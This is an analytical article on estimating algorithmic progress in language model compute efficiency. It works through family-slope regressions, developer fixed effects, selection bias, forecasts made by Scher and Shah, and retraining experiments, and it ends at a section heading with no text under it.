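Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticised the study in the comments below it, arguing that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the results. He said both are widely seen as models whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the models that followed look unusually efficient. He suggested estimating one rate for catching up with Llama and Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini, since a single average describes neither.

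Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. He also pointed out that the line at 45 remains very steep without Grok 3, at 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, and that the lines at 30, 35 and 40 include neither model but still give 16× to 26×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but said he preferred the median because removing effectively one data point, Grok 3, had moved the weighted mean a lot. He had also noticed that the steep line at 25 depended on EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a very small model whose high score he couldn't explain.

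Scher and Shah also discussed the missing closed models. Scher gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. With a good compute estimate for o1, the line at 45 might not have started with Grok 3, and its slope would be gentler. Shah agreed that this was a weakness but expected the omissions to make the measured rate too low in most cases. Neither could test this without compute figures that the developers have not published.

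Another commenter was concerned that Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially for older models, as estimates awaiting independent evaluation, and doesn't explain how it made them. These models are often at the start of a line. Scher replied that the scores looked plausible and that using only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself, gave a median of 17× and a weighted mean of about 70×. This makes it unlikely that the estimated scores caused the fast rates, but it doesn't rule out a different bias. The index includes tests of tool use that nobody was training models for in 2023, which puts the older models at a disadvantage.

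The most general objection, from Shah, was that the method is plainly too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much, since its rates run from 1.15× to 10^16× a year depending on the score and the choice of data. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number. His overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He had changed his mind because most of the results were well above the 3× he had previously believed.

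Shah also considers 3× too low for catch-up progress. He found 16× to 26× a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, rate for reaching the same benchmark scores, but he expects the underlying progress to be slower because newer models have had more training aimed at benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but cautions that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

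### Two forecasts for September 2026

Both men made checkable predictions of the least training compute that any model would have needed, by 29 September 2026, to score 65. Their starting point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 with an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
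|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13× (4× to 63×) |

Shah said his forecast relied on the index behaving regularly over the year, but it did not. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version both men used ended in December 2025. The next version dropped three of its ten tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. By the forecast date, only three of the original ten tests remained in the index, and Artificial Analysis removed those in October 2026.

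Taken literally, the forecasts would have looked bad because the index's scale had changed, which has nothing to do with efficiency. On 6 August 2026, the highest score on the index was 63, for Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so no model had reached 65 on the new scale, however much compute its developer had used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score had fallen to 32.9 on one later version of the index, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, and LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* lists it at 25.4.

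The starting point also seems to be wrong. LLMBase lists the model's results on the ten original tests, and their average is 57.1, not 65.9. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model that Artificial Analysis dates to 1 December 2025, scored 66. Scher's data probably lists the December model's score for the September model. This would hardly affect his median, but it would make both forecasts bolder than intended. If a DeepSeek model first scored 65 with about this much compute in December, a 20-fold fall by the following September would correspond to 36× a year, and Shah's 13-fold fall to 21×.

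Later releases don't settle the matter either. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the current index, far above the rescaled scores of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It is a much smaller model, but it didn't necessarily take less compute to train. If all 27 billion parameters are active, as the name suggests, and Alibaba used as many tokens as for Qwen3, training took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. To match Scher's central forecast, Alibaba would have had to train it on only 1.2 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters is more likely to come close, since training it on 15 trillion tokens would take just 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

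Neither forecaster appears to have published a verdict. Someone could reach one by running the ten original tests on small open-weight models released before the deadline, if their developers disclosed the token counts. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model a score of 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one could also look for the model that reached 144 with the least training compute by the same date. This would test the expected fall in compute, but not the forecasts as worded.

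## Using the slope within a family to separate compute from progress

A newer model usually outperforms an older one rather than matching it, and its developer has usually both improved the methods and used more compute. The trend in capability alone can't show how much each contributed. Models of several sizes trained with the same recipe can help separate the two, because they differ mainly in compute.

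Suppose a developer trains three models with the same recipe, using 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. They score 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 on a capability index, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.4. A year later, the developer releases a model that used 10^25 FLOP and scores 2.1, which is 0.7 more than the best old model. The tenfold increase in compute accounts for 0.4 of that, which leaves 0.3 for better methods. The old recipe would have needed 10^(0.3/0.4), or 5.6, times as much compute as the new model to reach the same score, so the annual rate of algorithmic progress is 5.6×.

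The estimated rate is very sensitive to the slope. If the smaller models had done slightly better, so that a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.3, better methods would have to account for 0.4 of the improvement. Each unit of improvement would also correspond to more compute. The estimated rate would then be 10^(0.4/0.3), or about 22× a year.

### A straight line within each family

The method assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at least within a family. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this on 77 base models from 21 families, including Llama, Qwen and the code-writing StarCoder. They collected scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, then looked for weighted combinations of scores that captured most of the variation between models.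 One combination, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80%, and three together captured about 97%.

Within each family for which they had comparable compute figures, the main combination rose almost linearly with log compute:

capability of a model ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

Each family has its own slope θ and intercept ν. A straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family (R² > 0.9). Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict how larger models would perform on complex tasks, so their equation has no date term and gives no rate of progress.

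An R² of 0.9 is weak evidence of a straight line when a family has only three to five models, as open families typically do. Three models equally spaced in log compute, with scores of 0, 0.3 and 1, would give an R² of 0.95, even though the second increase in score is more than twice as large as the first. An R² of 0.9 therefore supports a steady rise with compute but can't rule out a curve.

### From the slope to six times a year

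Ho and colleagues use the same kind of line for their main estimate of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. C is a model's score on their capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and F is its training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

The family slope k is the increase in capability for each unit of log compute. The term b, called algorithmic quality, is the part of the score that compute doesn't explain. It includes the effects of better data, architecture and post-training, but also any error in the score or the compute estimate.

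The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a line to the models in each family and average the slopes. The Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, give an average k of 0.168. Ten times more compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units.
2. Calculate b = C − k × ln F for every model with a compute estimate, leaving out distilled models.
3. Take the models that were at the frontier of capability when they came out, and fit a line to b against release date. It rises by 0.297 units a year.
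4. Convert that rise into compute. At a fixed capability, an increase of Δb in b lowers the required ln F by Δb/k, so the annual rate is e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9×.

Epoch AI rounds this to six times in its summary of the study, which covers models released up to 17 November 2025.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for roughly 0.30 of those units, a little over half. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to compute growing by a factor of e^(0.25/0.168), or about 4.5× a year. That is close to the 5× a year that the International AI Safety Report gives for the most compute-intensive models. The check is only approximate, because some frontier models have no compute estimate and are missing from the trend in b.

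Ho and colleagues repeated the third step with the models that had the highest b at release, instead of the highest capability. This frontier of algorithmic quality gives a higher central rate of 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. It leaves out very capable models that have a low b because their developers made up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of compute. But it is also more likely to include models whose compute F was underestimated, since that raises b.

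### The three Llama slopes

The average hides a large disagreement between the families:

| Family | k | Δb per year (95% interval) | Annual rate, capability frontier | Annual rate, algorithmic-quality frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

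These rates of progress are for a wider set of frontier models, not for Llama itself. Each row applies one family's slope to that same set, so the rows differ only in how much of the improvement is attributed to compute.

The 0.40 in the last row is probably a mistake. An interval of this kind should be symmetrical around the estimate, and the midpoint of 0.24 and 0.49 is about 0.37, which gives a rate of about 20× at the capability frontier. A Δb of 0.40 fits the 30× in the last column better than 0.37 does.

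To see how much k matters by itself, we can hold Δb at 0.30. The rate is then e^(0.30/0.20), or 4.5×, with the Llama 2 slope and e^(0.30/0.12), or 12×, with the Llama 3.1 slope. But Δb doesn't stay the same when k changes. A lower slope gives compute less credit for past improvements, so b has to rise faster. Writing ΔC for the yearly rise in capability and g for the yearly growth factor of compute, we can combine the two effects:

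annual rate = e^(ΔC/k) ÷ g

With ΔC at 0.55 and g at 4.5, this simple formula comes close to the published results:

| k | Source of k | Rate with Δb held at 0.30 | Rate when Δb changes with k | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Llama 3.1 | 12× | 22× | 20× |
| 0.168 | average | 6.0× | 5.9× | 6× |
| 0.18 | Llama 1 | 5.3× | 4.7× | 5× |
| 0.20 | Llama 2 | 4.5× | 3.5× | 4× |
| 0.22 | all models pooled (described below) | 3.9× | 2.7× | 2.7× |

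The second row must match because the value of g comes from it, but the others don't have to. Nearly all the disagreement between the estimates therefore comes from k.

### An interval that leaves out the slope

Each family's interval comes from the scatter of b around its trend and assumes k is known exactly. For the combined estimate, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50×, from the lowest end of the three family intervals to the highest. They say much of the uncertainty comes from k. The range covers the scatter of b and the differences between the three fitted slopes, but not the error in each slope, so it isn't a 95% interval for the 6× estimate.

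The slope estimated from a single family could have a large error. A line through four points leaves only two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for its slope is ±4.3 standard errors, compared with about ±2 in a large sample. If the fit had an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 0.168, the interval for k would run from 0.12 to 0.22, which covers every row of the table above, from 22× a year to 2.7×. With an R² of 0.9, the interval would just include zero, so the method could not set an upper limit on the rate.

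Averaging the slopes of the three families should help, but not a lot, because they differ so much. If we treat them as a random sample of the slopes that different recipes produce, the 95% interval for their mean is 0.06 to 0.27, which corresponds to rates from over 1,000× a year down to 1.7×. Three slopes from one company aren't a random sample, and the upper rate isn't a serious possibility. Still, the width of the interval shows that statistics alone can't produce a precise estimate from twelve models.

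Small errors in the capability scores also matter. The largest Llama 2 model took ten times as much compute as the smallest. Suppose the index placed the smallest model 0.1 units too low relative to the largest, which is about two months of progress at the frontier. The true slope would then be about 0.16 instead of 0.20, and the rate would rise from 3.5× to about 7×.

### Why is Llama 3.1 different?

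The Llama 3.1 slope is the outlier, and Ho and colleagues say they are more suspicious of it than of the others. They couldn't explain why it was so low, but kept the family because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the average k would be 0.19 and the rate about 4×.

The line may be flatter because Meta used the 405B flagship to improve the smaller models in post-training. Over-training can't explain the flatness, because it lowers the 8B model's score for its compute and so makes the line steeper.

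The low slope may also be right. Training compute for the three sizes of Llama 3.1 ranges from about 7 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas the largest model in the first two generations used 8.4 × 10^23. If extra compute brings diminishing returns at larger scales, the slope from the first two generations would be a poor estimate of the slope at the frontier. The Llama 3.1 slope would be more relevant, but a model with one straight line and one k would no longer be appropriate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship might not be linear.

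Another reason to keep Llama 3.1 is that its models span a 53-fold range of compute, compared with 14-fold for Llama 1 and tenfold for Llama 2, so an error in one score changes its fitted slope less.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in only three sizes, so the fourth model in the fit must be a variant or a close relative. A second 70B model, such as the later Llama 3.3, would hardly change the slope because it would lie near the middle of the compute range, but a much smaller model distilled from a larger one would flatten it.

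### Other ways to choose k

Ho and colleagues also tried estimates that use more models:

| Method | k | Δb per year (95% interval) | Annual rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× (range of 1× to 50× across families) |
| Distilled models included | 0.1625 | 0.3 (0.0 to 0.5) | 5× |
| One k from all models, capability frontier | 0.22 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |
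| One k from all models, algorithmic-quality frontier | 0.22 | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.34) | 3.5× (2.6× to 4.8×) |
| Least squares with a time trend | about 0.12 (implied) | 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) | 20× (7× to 40×) |

Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Qwen2.5, with a slope of 0.15. By itself, that slope gives a rate of 8× a year, with an interval of 4× to 20×. The slope is fairly low, as one would expect if the smaller models had learned from larger ones. Adding Qwen2.5 slightly lowers the average k, which should make progress look faster, but the combined rate falls from 6× to 5× because the trend in b now includes distilled models too. The 5× rate implies that Δb fell from 0.297 to about 0.26. The interval for Δb now starts at 0.0, so it barely excludes no progress, if at all.

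A pooled estimate fits one line to every model with a compute estimate, whatever its family or date. This uses far more data, and the 95% interval for k is 0.19 to 0.24. But it brings back the original problem that later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the effect of the methods. In the invented example at the start, a line from the 10^24 FLOP model to its successor would rise by 0.7 for a tenfold increase in compute, leaving no progress to measure. The bias is weaker in a real dataset, which also contains small recent models, but it still makes k too high and the rate too low. The narrow interval doesn't account for this bias, so 2.7× to 3.5× is better read as a cautious estimate than a precise one.

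The least-squares version adds the release date to the equation:

C = k × ln F + b × (years since the first model)

Here b is the yearly improvement at fixed compute, not the quality of an individual model. Ho and colleagues report b as 0.37 and the rate as 20×, which together imply a k of about 0.12. With the date in the equation, the regression estimates k mainly from differences between models released at around the same time. Some of those models used a lot of compute for an ordinary score, while others scored well with little. Both kinds of model weaken the apparent effect of compute, as do random errors in the compute estimates. This lowers k and raises the estimated rate, which probably explains much of the gap between the two regressions.

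Ho and colleagues warn that compute and better methods grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate with least squares. They use the result mainly as a check, but it offers little reassurance, because adding a date to the equation moves the estimate from about 3× to 20× a year. The family slopes lie between the two regression estimates or close to one of them, and they have the advantage of comparing models released together. But Ho and colleagues assume that k never changes. If better methods also make the line steeper, the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute, and no single annual rate applies at every scale.

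### The same calculation with task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make a closely related estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They use the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead of an index of benchmark scores. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

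They divide the yearly growth in log time horizon by the effect of log compute when algorithms stay the same, then subtract the yearly growth in log compute. This is the logarithm of the formula e^(ΔC/k) ÷ g, with time horizon in place of capability. The result is 1.265, a rate of e^1.265, or about 3.5× a year.

The 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37×. Unlike the family intervals of Ho and colleagues, it accounts for error in the estimated effect of compute as well as in the time-horizon data, so it better reflects how uncertain this kind of calculation is. The central estimate is lower than 6×, but the two results are compatible. They aren't fully independent, since both use training compute data from Epoch AI.

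### Are three families enough?

Scher is right that Ho and colleagues rely on too few models to estimate k. They use a wider set of models for the trend in b, but this doesn't correct an error in k, because every value of b depends on k.

Ho and colleagues prefer the within-family method because it holds the recipe fixed, which gives some basis for separating the effects of compute and methods. The direct approach needs several models of similar capability, starting from one that was at the frontier, and those conditions exclude most of the data. The direct estimates are broadly consistent with the main result, which gives Ho and colleagues slightly more confidence in it, but they describe all their estimates as highly uncertain.

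A frontier line can be badly wrong if one model has an unusual score or compute estimate, while the family method can be wrong if performance improves differently with compute under Meta's training recipes than under other developers'. Adding more frontier models would help with the first problem, but addressing the second would require model families from other developers.

No update with more families seems to have appeared. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists its work on the subject, has entries up to September 2026, but none of the titles suggests a new estimate of k. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a broader judgement that allowed for all training compute, including post-training. His best guess was around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but he added that this guess might change from day to day.

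Newer releases may not solve the problem, even if developers publish more sizes. Qwen3 and Llama 4 both include distilled models. Comparing sizes in such a family shows how well the developer can transfer the flagship's abilities to smaller models, but not how extra compute affects performance under a fixed recipe. A good new estimate of k would need at least four base models from each of several developers, with each developer's models trained from scratch on the same data and spread over a wide range of compute.

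## Regressions across many developers and the bias from unobserved quality

A dozen Llama models are too few to estimate precisely how performance rises with compute. Pooling hundreds of models from many developers reduces the random error, and comparing models released at about the same time helps separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. But developers use different methods, so the regression has to account for those differences.

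The usual tool is a fixed effect, a constant that the regression estimates for each group. A release-date fixed effect is the number of points that all models from one period have in common, whoever made them. A developer fixed effect is the number of points that all models from one developer have in common, whenever they came out. Suppose two invented developers, P and Q, release six models over two years:

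| Year | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 10^23 | 30 |
| 1 | P | 10^24 | 40 |
| 1 | Q | 10^23 | 40 |
| 2 | P | 10^24 | 45 |
| 2 | Q | 10^23 | 45 |
| 2 | Q | 10^24 | 55 |

In this example, ten times more compute adds 10 points, a year adds 5, and Q scores 10 points higher than P at the same compute and year. The true efficiency gain is therefore 10^(5/10), or 3.2×, per year. A regression on compute and year alone estimates that ten times more compute adds 5 points and a year adds 10, which implies a gain of 10^(10/5), or 100×, per year. A regression with a fixed effect for each developer recovers the true values exactly.

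The first regression fails for two reasons. In each year, the weaker developer tended to use more compute, which makes compute look less useful than it is. Q also made more of the second year's models, so part of Q's lead looks like progress over time.

### A shared gain of 7.5×

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted this kind of regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on the website Hugging Face. The performance measure is the score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing:

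ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + β × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The left side of the regression is the log-odds of the score, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The regression uses three periods, ten major developers, and three groups for all other developers. The residual is the part of each model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

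A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, and moving from the first period to the last adds 0.692. The shared efficiency gain is therefore 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The first period runs from October 2022 to September 2023 and the last from July 2024 to March 2025, so their midpoints are 19.5 months apart. The annual gain is 7.5^(12/19.5), or about 3.5×.

The slope is again the main source of uncertainty. Its standard error is 0.192, and moving it by two standard errors in either direction changes the annual rate to 2.3× or 11×, even with the period effect held fixed. The gain was also uneven, since the middle period, centred on February 2024, has an effect of 0.702, slightly above that of the last period. Taken literally, these estimates imply that efficiency improved about tenfold a year until early 2024 and then stopped improving.

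The choice of models matters as much. Applying the same formula to the study's other regressions gives very different rates:

| Sample | Models | Slope β | Period effect | Gain over 19.5 months | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Major developers, less compute than the median | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
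| Major developers, more compute than the median | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× | 11× |

The period effects in the second and third rows are too imprecise to rule out zero progress. The last row has a much flatter slope, possibly because the compute figures for large closed models are partly guesswork, and random errors in compute flatten the estimated slope.

The sample also contains fewer than 809 independent observations. On the leaderboard, 770 of the models derive from only 211 base models, and fine-tuned copies of one base model have almost the same training compute.

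Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data don't cover compute used while answering. They also left out most of the more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard, since they could use only those with a known number of training tokens. They didn't run the analysis on GPQA or any coding test. The only other benchmark they checked was MATH Level 5, where they found a shared gain of 11×, or about 4.4× a year.

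### Has the boundary moved since 2024?

A larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for the stall after early 2024. Using about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, the researchers studied the best results at each level of compute rather than the average model. They fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models released in one period should fall on or below, and counted how many models from the next period rose above it.

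On four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of newer models on or below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. But on MATH Level 5, newer models kept exceeding the curve, mostly at the high-compute end. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested another 2,400 open-weight models released up to March 2026.

This suggests that an annual rate estimated from MMLU-Pro alone could be close to 1× after mid-2024, while a rate estimated from mathematics would be much higher. But the method isn't very sensitive. Only 2% of models should exceed the curve, so an error of two percentage points could mean that twice as many did. The two studies also share much of their data. Increasing over-training of small models could also hide improvements in methods.

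### Up to 61× between developers

Each developer effect can also be converted into a compute factor. By this estimate, Microsoft and Nvidia are about 61 times more compute-efficient than the group of small developers, Alibaba's Qwen 7 times, Meta 5 times and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Mertens and colleagues see this as clear evidence of a "secret sauce", meaning proprietary methods that give a developer a lasting advantage.

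Some of these differences probably come from what the compute figures include. To make Nvidia's Minitron 4B, one of the models in the study, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, 2024) pruned a 15-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens. They then retrained the pruned model on 94 billion tokens, with the original model as its teacher. Mertens and colleagues list Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, which matches the retraining alone. Training the original model took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 300 times as much.

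Omitting the original model's compute affects one of the study's most striking results. Among the major developers, the least compute needed for a corrected MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B. Adding the original model's compute to Minitron's turns that fall into a sixfold rise. A developer who already has the large model does save compute. But Muralidharan and colleagues put the saving at only 1.8× for the whole family of three models, even though each smaller one needs up to 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch.

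DeepSeek's low position probably reflects the opposite error. The study lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 18 times too high, apparently because it counts total instead of active parameters. The study estimates that Nvidia is about 27 times more efficient than DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek-V2 matched Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B on GPQA Diamond with one-eighteenth of the compute.

The same entry weakens a check on the study's claim that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The main comparison is between Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose compute is an outside estimate. To avoid such estimates, Mertens and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 as the newer model. Counting only active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 took about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, not 70 times. At the study's slope, compute would then account for about 0.5 points of the 1.8-point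 rise in log-odds, rather than 1.5.

### Up to 41× within one developer

The residuals matter most for anyone following a single model family. After allowing for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times less compute than one at the 10th percentile. This range combines the models of all ten major developers, with each model measured against its developer's average. On MATH Level 5, the difference is 186-fold.

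If the residuals are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, two models picked at random from one developer and one period would typically differ in efficiency by a factor of 4, and one pair in five would differ by more than a factor of 14. If the true rate were 3.5× a year, the measured gain between two random models released a year apart would fall between 0.25× and 48× in 80% of cases.

Steady progress of 3.5× a year, plus ordinary variation between models, is therefore compatible with both the gain of less than 1.2× in a year from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3.1 8B and the 11× gain in 7.5 months from Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The measured gain between two generations can depend more on which models are compared than on the time between them.

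The 41× figure probably overstates the problem for a careful comparison. It reflects errors in the compute figures and the inclusion of models tuned for special purposes, which may do badly on MMLU-Pro. It also includes real progress if one developer improved faster than the rest. Two general-purpose base models of similar size should differ less, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

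### When compute depends on hidden quality

Including more models reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if efficient developers systematically choose larger or smaller training runs. Whitfill makes this argument about the perplexity study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and says it applies to almost all estimates from observed models.

His starting point is that their equation gives every developer the same quality of methods in a given year. In reality some developers have better methods, and the data don't record which. For simplicity, he looks only at training data D and ignores the other parts of the loss. The true relation is then:

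ln(loss) = constant − β × ln D − b × t − β × ε

Here t is the date and ε is hidden quality, which is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than average for that date. The yearly growth in data efficiency is b/β. A researcher who can't observe ε has to fit the equation without its last term.

That would do no harm if ε were unrelated to D. But developers test their methods in small experiments before they decide how large a run to pay for, so the two are probably related. The direction of the bias depends on how:

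- If developers with better methods use more data, their low loss comes partly from the methods, but the regression attributes it to data. The estimated β is too high, and the rate of progress comes out too low.
- If developers with better methods use less data, the estimated β is too low, and the rate comes out too high. The invented example of P and Q has this pattern.

The quality of a company's methods could plausibly be correlated with scale in either direction. A company with an excellent data team may have both the largest dataset and the best methods. But a company whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a huge run, while a competitor with worse methods may try to make up for them with scale. Errors in the compute figures push the measured correlation towards the negative, because a model with an overstated figure looks both large and inefficient.

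Whitfill used simulations to estimate the size of the bias, taking the dataset sizes and dates from the perplexity study. He set the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year and ran 1,000 simulations for each degree of correlation between hidden quality and the logarithm of dataset size. The estimated growth rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much hidden quality varies.

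He also makes a rough guess at the actual bias. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Since the growth rate is b/β, their rate could be about nine times too high. Their preprint's data-efficiency growth of 0.90 a year would then fall to 0.10, or 1.1× a year instead of 2.5×. Anson Ho, who led the study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

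Selection is unlikely to explain the whole ninefold gap. By Whitfill's formula, it could do so only if a developer with ten times more data than others at the same date had methods that used data almost eight times less efficiently, which would be a very strong relationship. Ho and colleagues also left out the loss that would remain with unlimited data, which lowers the fitted β even without selection. Whitfill says the two values could differ for many reasons and calls the factor of nine a first pass.

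### Time horizons and a shared slope

Whitfill's later study with Snodin and Becker, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, partly avoids the problem by estimating the effect of compute within families. It uses 30 data points from several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each combination of family and benchmark gets its own constant, which works like a fixed effect, and all the combinations share one slope, so differences in quality between Meta and Alibaba can't distort it.

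The slope is about 0.454, which means ten times more training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. METR's horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so its natural logarithm grew by about 1.19 a year. Dividing by the slope gives 2.6, the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute. Actual compute grew 3.9× a year, which accounts for about 1.35 of that. The remainder is the study's estimate of the gain from better methods, equivalent to 3.5× a year.

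The 95% interval, about 2× to 40×, is wide partly because the slope comes from only two families. METR measured the Llama models' horizons directly, but less carefully than usual, and the study inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. The relationship also seems to level off for the largest models, and a lower slope there would raise the estimated rate, as with Llama 3.1 in the benchmark index.

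The result depends just as much on the trend in horizons. If the horizon doubled every four months while compute grew at the same speed, the calculation would give about 25× a year. Selection bias could also return at this step, because both trends come from models made by several developers. If the later models came from developers with better methods, the calculation would count part of that difference as progress.

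### Remedies and their cost in models

Comparing models from the same developer removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant over time. It doesn't remove the effect of selection within a company, which may save its largest training run for its most promising recipe. It also leaves small samples, with about 12 models for each major developer in the Mertens study and only three pairs of successive generations among the open families with published token counts.

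If developers published their training recipes, a regression could account for some of the unobserved quality by including variables such as whether a model was distilled from a teacher model or how much synthetic text it was trained on. But developers rarely disclose even basic details. Mertens and colleagues found the amount of training data for only 291 models, and most developers didn't say how much data they used for fine-tuning. A study that required the full data mix and training code would have far fewer models.

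Whitfill also suggests using an instrument, a variable that changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting the quality of its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, if the developer didn't use the wait to improve its methods. Export controls are a worse candidate because a shortage of chips gives developers a reason to find more efficient methods. The estimate would use only the variation in compute that the instrument causes. If that were a tenth of the total, a study would need about ten times as many models to match the precision of an ordinary regression. No one seems to have tried this approach for language models.

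Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher chooses how much compute each method gets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* retrains models this way, but each run costs money, which limits the experiments to models far smaller than Llama or Qwen.

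## Checking the rate against retraining experiments, parameter counts and prices

Parameter counts and prices offer other checks on the rate besides retraining experiments. They are public for many models whose training compute is unknown, but they don't measure training compute itself.

### Retraining old and new methods

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT trained small language models on the same collection of web pages with methods from different years, and compared how much compute each method needed to reach a given loss. The comparison therefore excludes improvements in data and everything that happens after pre-training.

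The oldest method was the LSTM, the standard recurrent network for language modelling before the Transformer. The team compared it with a "Retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, and a "Modern" one with four later refinements. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, so the smallest Llama 1 model had about 240 times as many parameters as the largest of them. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the runs used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17.

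The team also swapped single components in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD | 1.87× (1.67× in a later revision) |
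| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | less than 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for the four refinements predicts a gain of 3.4× from the Retro to the Modern Transformer, but the measured gain was only 1.3×, or 2.7× when read from individual training curves instead of fitted ones. The team also found that inventors reported larger gains for their own methods than later independent tests did, so multiplying the reported gains would exaggerate progress even more.

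### A gain that grows with compute

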